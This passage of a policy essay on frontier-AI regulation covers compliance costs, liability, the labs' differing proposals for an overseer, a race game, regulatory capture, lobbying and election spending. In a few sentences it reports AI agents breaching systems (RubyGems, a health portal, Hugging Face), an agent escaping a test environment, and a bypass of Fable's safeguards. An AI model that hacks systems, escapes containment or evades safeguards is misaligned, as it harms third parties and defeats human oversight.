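Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, so rules can protect large ones from competition. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. Such estimates mostly concern uses that the Act classes as high-risk, like hiring software.

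Estimates for American laws on frontier AI are lower. Rinehart, a critic of the RAISE Act, asked several language models how many hours a frontier company would need to comply with the 2025 draft. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year after that. This method is weak, and the range is wide. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* gives an average wage of $56.40 an hour, which California's economists used for similar work. At that rate, even the highest first-year estimate comes to about $160,000, or 0.03% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The final law is also lighter than the draft, which required regular outside audits.

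California and New York treat a company as a large frontier developer if its annual revenue is above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies covered at about five to eight. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily meet. According to Kahn, Amodei told another critic, the investor Gavin Baker, in an August post that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies below a threshold of revenue or training cost.

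The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, shows what can happen without a broad exemption. It applies to companies of almost any size, and economists have studied it extensively. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture investment in young European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones.

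*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15%, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17% as Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. None of these studies puts a value on the privacy that people gained, and a law on personal data applies to far more businesses than a law on frontier models. But they do support the narrower claim that rules without exemptions can hurt small companies and help large ones.

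Critics reply that exemptions may not last. Sacks warned of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" that would start as voluntary and become compulsory, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). The record is mixed. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold and dropped independent audits in response to opponents. But Illinois has since brought audits back, and in November 2026 California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside companies, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

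Open-weight models are the harder case because anyone can download the weights, and developers cannot then monitor users or recall copies. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, which is impossible once copies are on other people's computers. CSIS notes that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York have dropped this requirement. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, objected that the draft RAISE Act would discourage developers from releasing open models by making them liable for harm done with versions that other people had modified.

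An exemption for open models would answer the objection but weaken the rule. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If a regulator held back a closed model because of a dangerous ability, an open model might well have it four months later. Basing exemptions on company size does not solve the problem either. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Exemptions can therefore protect ordinary start-ups with little loss of safety, but when a small company has a highly capable open model, regulators must choose between keeping it open and controlling it.

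### Whether existing law is enough

In September 2026 Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, an objection that applies to any regulator, however well designed. He told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede liability (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

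In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell wrote that liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and that it saves administrative costs because courts act only when harm occurs. He argued that regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Developers do know more about their models than officials do, which favors liability. But the worst harms would exceed what any developer could pay, and victims may have trouble finding out who harmed them.

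Someone who doesn't know that an AI agent caused damage cannot sue its developer. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May and in a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. Fraud law has a similar limit because it punishes false statements about safety. A company that makes no statement has little to fear from it unless another law requires one.

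American liability law is also unsettled. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a bill in September 2025 to class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). The bill would be largely unnecessary if courts already treated AI that way. OpenAI and Anthropic have backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for catastrophes, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047 the worst of the bills then in circulation because it would make developers liable, according to Fortune (2024). Sacks and Casado are entitled to disagree, but an industry cannot offer liability as the alternative to a regulator while fighting the laws that would establish that liability.

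From 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, but Europe has chosen both liability and regulation, because the AI Act also applies. The new liability rules compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use them to recover its losses from a break-in.

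Sacks's worry that approval would displace liability is justified in some cases, depending on how legislators write the law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many lawsuits over its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not stop a patient from suing over inadequate warnings. Congress had written an express preemption clause for devices but not for prescription drugs. A law on frontier AI could state that passing a review is no defence in court, so companies would face both the regulator and lawsuits.

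## Why do some of these firms ask to be regulated?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all asked for an overseer in 2026, although each would bear the costs of one. A company that asks for rules in general terms may be sincere, or it may expect to profit from them. Its position on the specific powers an overseer should have is better evidence of its motives, and the companies' proposals differ a good deal on these.

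### What each leader asked for

On 2 June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a federal law. CAISI, the American testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. But Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a company could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to meet its deadlines. The law would also override state laws on the same risks.

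Eight days later Dario Amodei asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies make them badly. Under his plan, independent testers would check each model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks and with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic's summary of the plan, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds fines based on worldwide revenue that rise with each repeated breach. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

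Sam Altman's idea of an international forum came up at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He set it out in the Financial Times on 1 July. The forum would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) calls enforcement "the open question", because inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant but outsiders see little of what happens in a data centre. Demis Hassabis published his plan for an industry-funded standards body two weeks after Altman set out his.

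After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the leaders began to talk about slowing development as well as testing its results. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that developers in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

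On 30 November Amodei outlined a law whose most unusual element is a "speed limit", under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training as well as releases. On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

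| Proposal in 2026 | What would be compulsory | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, 2 June | Evaluation by CAISI; yearly outside audits | Nothing; CAISI could only recommend changes |
| Amodei's agency, 10 June | Independent tests for four risks; security standards; incident reports | The government could block or reverse a release |
| Altman's forum, 1 July | Common standards for members | Loss of access to the technology |
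| Hassabis's standards body, 14 July | Nothing at first; later, review before release | Later, exclusion from the American market |
| Amodei's legislation, 30 November | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, a 60- to 90-day wait | The government could block training or release |
| OpenAI's capability limits, 30 November | Proof of safeguards at each limit | Not specified |

### A race that no company can leave alone

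The simplest explanation is that the leaders fear what they are building but would fall behind if they slowed down alone. OpenAI has published a warning that is awkward for a company selling the product. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved the safety problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

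A game with two companies shows how a company can have such a fear and still refuse to act alone. Each company has a finished model and must choose whether to wait 60 days for a review. Suppose a company loses $2 billion in profit if it waits alone and $0.3 billion if both wait. The $1.7 billion difference is business that moves to the rival. Waiting also reduces a company's expected loss from a disaster by $0.5 billion, as in the earlier worked example. The table shows the company's gain and then the rival's, in billions of dollars, compared with neither waiting.

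| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | +0.2, +0.2 | −1.5, +1.7 |
| Company releases | +1.7, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

The company does better by releasing, whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, the company earns $1.7 billion by releasing and $0.2 billion by waiting. If the rival releases, the company loses $1.5 billion by waiting. The rival faces the same choice, so both release, although each would be $0.2 billion better off if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the company is not being hypocritical when it opposes waiting alone but favours a rule that makes everyone wait.

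A promise to wait would probably not hold, because a company that broke it would earn $1.5 billion more than one that kept it. To deter this, the expected penalty must exceed that gain. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion. The EU's maximum fine, about $2 billion for a company of Anthropic's size, would be enough only if inspectors caught more than three breaches in four. A smaller fine can work when detection is more likely, which is one reason to put evaluators inside companies. Repeated rounds help a little, because a company that cheats once may lose its rival's cooperation afterwards. But a company would need nine rounds of joint waiting to earn more than it would from a single betrayal, and one that expects AI to speed up its own research is unlikely to be that patient.

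The result also depends on how dangerous the company thinks its model is. The company would oppose even a rule for everyone if waiting cut its expected loss by less than $0.3 billion, and it would wait even if its competitors didn't if waiting cut that loss by more than $2 billion. On the earlier example's assumptions, a company wants a common rule but won't wait alone if it puts the chance of disaster between 0.6% and 4%.

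Waiting costs the company more if the rule does not cover all its rivals. If a Chinese developer took enough customers to raise the cost of joint waiting above $0.5 billion, the company would turn against the rule. Amodei's position also depends on what uncovered rivals would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

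The race explanation predicts that companies will take precautions alone when these require little sacrifice, and ask for a law to impose the more demanding ones. Anthropic did roughly that in November. It adopted its own speed limit of 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require, and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This suggests that investors did not regard these steps as a serious sacrifice, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. OpenAI's pause in September is more likely to have been one. After an agent escaped from a test environment, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", but it has not published the figure.

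David Sacks, the president's adviser, rejected the whole argument in September. He replied that the developers are the frontier, so they can simply agree not to build superintelligence. He also told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin reported. These two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to delay products could well break it. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. If Sacks means only that each company may slow down separately, the game explains why few will. He is right, however, that an antitrust exemption is valuable to companies whatever their motives, because competitors who are allowed to discuss release dates can also keep prices up.

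### Raising rivals' costs

Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He repeated the charge of regulatory capture when Amodei published his November plan. He argued that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use, because of its fixed costs.

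*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes how a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs more. Suppose a rule costs the market leader $1 per subscription and its rivals $5, and the market price rises by $3. The leader then earns $2 more on each subscription, and profits overall unless it loses too many customers. In a well-known American case that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal-mining company alleged that large ones had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages across the industry. The large mines used more machinery and less labour, so higher wages would have hurt them less.

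A company with this motive should want high fixed costs and few exemptions. But Anthropic's framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Most of the small custom models that Sacks worries about would fall outside those limits, so his complaint does not fit Anthropic's June proposal well.

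The charge is stronger against rules for companies about to reach the frontier. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the top tier, and notes that the blueprint does not define the threshold. If compliance costs $20 million a year, as assumed earlier, a company that has just reached $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance. That could discourage some investors, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford it. The cost of computing power is the larger barrier to entry.

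A rule could also protect the leading firm from rivals of its own size. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei proposed a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down equally, the leading company keeps its lead. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

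But a leader that wanted only to protect its position would do better to ask for expensive paperwork than for the speed limit, because the limit most slows whichever company has the best new model. Suppose a new model would speed up the leader's research by 50% and a weaker rival's by 10%. During a 60-day wait, the leader would lose 30 days of extra progress and the rival would lose six.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and the companies that object

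The American economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why it may not matter much whether a supporter of regulation is sincere. Many towns in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day each week without legal competition. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. If Yandle is right, supporters who stand to profit from a rule will endorse its moral aim and concentrate on its details. This would not settle whether the moral aim is right, since alcohol does harm whether or not bootleggers profit from a ban.

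The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit from a cartel that the government protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. A single frontier developer can employ both. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to pace automated AI research. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. These employees may not share their shareholders' interests, and they might leave a company that ignored them.

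A reputation for caution can also benefit a firm without any law. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to say so to the companies they turned down. He says rivals then become more interested in the same practices. He offers this as evidence of a "race to the top", and it may be, but it also means Anthropic gains something from asking for regulation even if Congress never acts.

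The companies and investors that object have interests too. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, which would lose if rules favoured established developers. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every size, so it would lose sales if AI development slowed and has little to gain from keeping small developers out. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and that safe development should happen in the open. Later that year he argued that separate state rules would bring the industry to a halt and that federal regulation would be wiser, so he did not oppose all regulation.

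Meta has been more willing to make promises than to accept outside constraints. It signed the voluntary White House accord, but in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. In July 2026 Axios reported hearing that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was working on a memo of his own about regulation.

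### The summer of 2026

Even without a regulator, companies may not be free to release what they like, though that is the alternative they usually have in mind. On 12 June 2026, two days after Amodei called for a power to block releases, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence. Anthropic then switched both models off for everybody.

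Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which are meant to keep users from the hacking abilities of its underlying model, Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in one narrow case and could elicit similar abilities from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no controls. The government's letter to Anthropic contained no details of the security concern.

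The legal basis was doubtful as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and that the company restored access the next day.

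OpenAI had a milder experience. Under pressure from the administration, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. Altman said the company made "many changes" during talks with officials before the public release on 9 July, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that both companies still complained that the government had gone further than the problems it found justified. By July, after complaints from Silicon Valley about improvised intervention, the administration was considering an independent body with industry input.

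The numbers from the game illustrate how such interventions change a company's calculation. Suppose an order that takes one company's model off the market for 60 days while its rival keeps selling costs that company $2 billion, and a review that makes both companies wait costs each $0.3 billion. If the chance of such an order is above 15%, the company should prefer the review, even if it thinks AI poses no danger. Anthropic's models were offline for only 19 days, which would cost about $0.6 billion at the same daily rate and raise the break-even chance to almost half.

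This argument for a regulator works only if the regulator replaces improvised intervention. A new law would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place unless Congress limited them, so companies could face both those powers and the regulator. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued for legislation, saying that officials were using powers designed for other purposes, without due process for the affected company.

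### Heading off something stricter

A company may also ask for a mild rule because it expects a harsh one. If so, it should ask more urgently as the threat grows, favour weak powers for the regulator, and seek preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. OpenAI's June blueprint fits this description fairly well. It would end state laws on frontier safety and give the federal evaluator no power to block a model. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI has the methods to replace them. But the blueprint would also make evaluations compulsory and reject a blanket protection from liability for severe harm. A company that wanted only to escape regulation would be unlikely to propose those terms.

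The idea that firms ask for regulation to head off harsher rules doesn't fit Amodei's June plan well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that the plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, so there was no harsher federal proposal for it to head off. By November, the threat of harsher rules was more plausible. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses of Congress in January. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for federal rules months before the election, so the change in Congress may explain why they published when they did, but it explains little about why they wanted rules.

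### General statements and specific powers

Anthropic's specific positions match its general one more closely than the other firms' do. It asked for a power that could remove its own products from sale, fines linked to its revenue, and federal preemption only on strict terms. When the government did remove its products, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear". The June plan already contained protections against arbitrary decisions, so Anthropic did not invent this condition as an excuse.

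Anthropic has accepted that somebody else should make the decision, but it is still unclear after this episode how it would respond to a lawful refusal that it thought mistaken. The government acted over cyberattacks, one of the four risks on Anthropic's own list, and Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A properly constituted agency might set a standard just as strict.

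Anthropic's change of position could reflect new evidence or the company's growth. In 2025 it supported laws that required only transparency, and Amodei says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, California's stricter bill of 2024. He attributes the change to new evidence, above all the hacking abilities of Mythos. Over the same period, the company also grew large enough to bear heavy compliance costs easily, so the timing alone cannot separate the two explanations. The blocking power is more informative, because a large company can absorb the cost of paperwork more easily than the loss of its main product.

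OpenAI's general statements on regulation go further than its specific proposals. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September, OpenAI's *AI policy window* asked for common standards on "when development should slow or stop". Yet neither the company's June blueprint nor its November proposal names a body with the power to stop a company that refuses to slow down or stop. OpenAI may want its rivals to slow down too without letting an official decide when, or it may expect to gain a reputation for supporting regulation while avoiding the constraint.

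Google and Microsoft have committed to less. Hassabis would start with voluntary review, and in November he endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that "there is no path forward without regulation", but a company could agree with that and still oppose every regulator that a legislature might realistically create.

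Some critics therefore examine the companies' political spending as well as their proposals. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called some of OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting good. He also pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports policies friendly to the AI industry and whose donors include Brockman.

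## How do firms try to shape or stop a regulator, and what has their money achieved?

Companies publish their proposals for a regulator but do most of their lobbying in private. Election spending is easier to follow because American political funds have to report it. Much of the evidence about companies' other efforts to influence regulation comes from news reports and people who have watched companies at work, and two groups of researchers have tried to organize it.

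### Two studies of influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and Britain. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in American AI policy. Setting the agenda came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (including lobbying) in 13, influence over academics in ten, and control of information in nine. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time.

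Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and one of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. The experts were therefore more worried about companies preventing a strong regulator than about the kind of capture Stigler described. Most did not think American policy had been captured. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public. The experts named 14 goals that regulation should serve, so they might not have agreed on which policies harm the public.

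The study records informed opinion and does not measure effects on policy. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews took place before the industry set up its big election funds, so the low ranking of donations is out of date.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, drawn from earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions about the news. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and what the paper calls "elusion of law", such as ignoring or misreading copyright and privacy rules.

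That total is a poor measure of companies' influence. The list includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim" alongside bribery, and an act counts whether or not it changed any policy. Birhane and colleagues state that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected regulation. Two people labelled each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 they had none in common, and they settled the differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had collected but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Companies certainly lobby more often than Reuters writes about it, so counting news stories overrepresents whatever journalists can see.

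### How the main channels work

In direct lobbying, a company's representative meets a legislator's staff who are drafting or considering a bill, explains what it would cost, and often suggests different wording. Staff cover many subjects at once, so ready-made wording saves them work. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because a refusal looks like a snub.

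Donations make meetings with senior officials easier to get. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the attendees as donors. Lobbyists need access before they can persuade officials, but the experiment did not measure its effect on votes.

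Companies also lobby through trade associations. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore support rules in its own name while paying an association that fights them. Legislators may also take the association's position for the whole industry's view, although its largest members may have the most say in it.

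Control of technical information is different because a company can use it without asking anyone for anything. Developers decide what outsiders learn about a model. Experts in the study gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 with much less technical detail than its earlier models. Companies can also publicise their best examples, or shift a policy argument to technical details, which they know better than anyone else. A former congressional staffer compared debating those details with companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

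*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rely on the dominant technology companies for expertise risk regulatory capture. Much of that expertise is real, so refusing to listen would not help. A former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave Congress useful facts mixed with points that suited their employer, and legislators had to tell the two apart.

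Hiring between companies and government gives companies access and information. Wei and colleagues report that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but it is one of the largest companies in the field and might have had two anyway.

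Better evidence comes from *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), in which the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so their clients must have been paying largely for the connection. One of the experts expected more such hiring once rules on AI take effect, because a company's survival could depend on how an agency interprets one line of law.

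Companies influence research with money and with computing power, which universities need to study large models and mostly cannot afford. They need not change anybody's conclusions, because, as the former staffer pointed out, a company can support academics who already agree with it. Those academics' views then reach legislators more often than the views of equally good researchers without a sponsor. Other funders can have the same effect. The laboratory behind Birhane and colleagues' paper receives grants from foundations, including Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation, that have their own views on technology companies.

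Setting the agenda means influencing which question legislators try to answer. If they start by asking how to stay ahead of China, a mandatory review looks like a burden before anyone has discussed what it might prevent. A company's voluntary safety plan can also become the starting point for a law, so that legislators debate whether to write existing practice into the statute. Companies and their trade associations also make their case to the public. One association, TechNet, put $25 million into an advertising campaign about the benefits of AI.

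Birhane and colleagues found arguments of this kind in 49 of their 100 articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15). They classify these arguments as narratives that justify capture. That classification assumes the arguments are wrong, but the evidence partly supports some of them.

### What companies spend on lobbying

American companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent an average of about $226,000 a day on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. That comes to roughly $20 million for the quarter. The six companies hired 307 lobbyists in total.

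The older technology companies have had much larger lobbying budgets than the newer AI developers. In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24.4 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These totals don't show how much went toward AI rules, because companies have to list the subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each, and Meta also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety. The totals also exclude advertising and research grants. The number of lobbyists is a little more informative. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

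### The election funds

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. They usually buy advertisements for or against a candidate. They must name their donors, but some non-profit groups that work alongside them do not have to.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, also lists the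 search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, as backers. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that such donors say they want to keep the United States from losing the AI race to China.

Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. It also has a non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. Citation Needed, researcher Molly White's newsletter, tracks the funds and counted $75.8 million in the three super PACs by July. Some of the difference may be money in Build American AI, where outsiders cannot trace it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading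 the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Meta has aimed its own funds mainly at state politics, where most American AI laws have passed. The online tracker lists one fund for Texas, one for Illinois, one for California with $20 million, and a fourth with $45 million. When its figures were compiled, the funds had spent only $1.9 million, and the two largest had spent nothing.

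Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. It supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave $20 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action, which received another $30 million from undisclosed sources, according to the tracker. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the gift on elections. The gift can still help its campaigns, because paying for the group's other work leaves more of its remaining money for elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money.

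White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The Nation (2026), a left-wing magazine, argued that funds linked to both companies and to Meta oppose candidates who promise to take on the AI lobby. Public First's money comes largely from people with an interest in AI, but its stated aim is stricter rules, so a victory for one of its candidates is hardly evidence that the industry has stopped a regulator.

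### A strategy from the cryptocurrency industry

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed. The strategy is to raise so much money that every legislator hears about it, then spend heavily against a few opponents of the industry as a warning to others. The fund also supports friendly candidates in both parties so that it has allies whoever wins. Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who criticized cryptocurrency. Fairshake claimed credit when Brown lost his seat in 2024.

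The advertisements often have nothing to do with the industry's own concerns. In Texas, AI funds ran some that did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). This makes sense if the aim is to elect a friendly candidate, because voters may care more about other subjects or may dislike AI. A win for a candidate backed by such advertisements therefore does not show that voters agree with the industry about regulation.

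A fund can also make itself look more powerful by supporting candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in 2026 Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only ten of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. A fund with no influence that backed 80 certain winners and 20 candidates with an even chance would expect to win 90% of its races.

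### The campaign against Alex Bores

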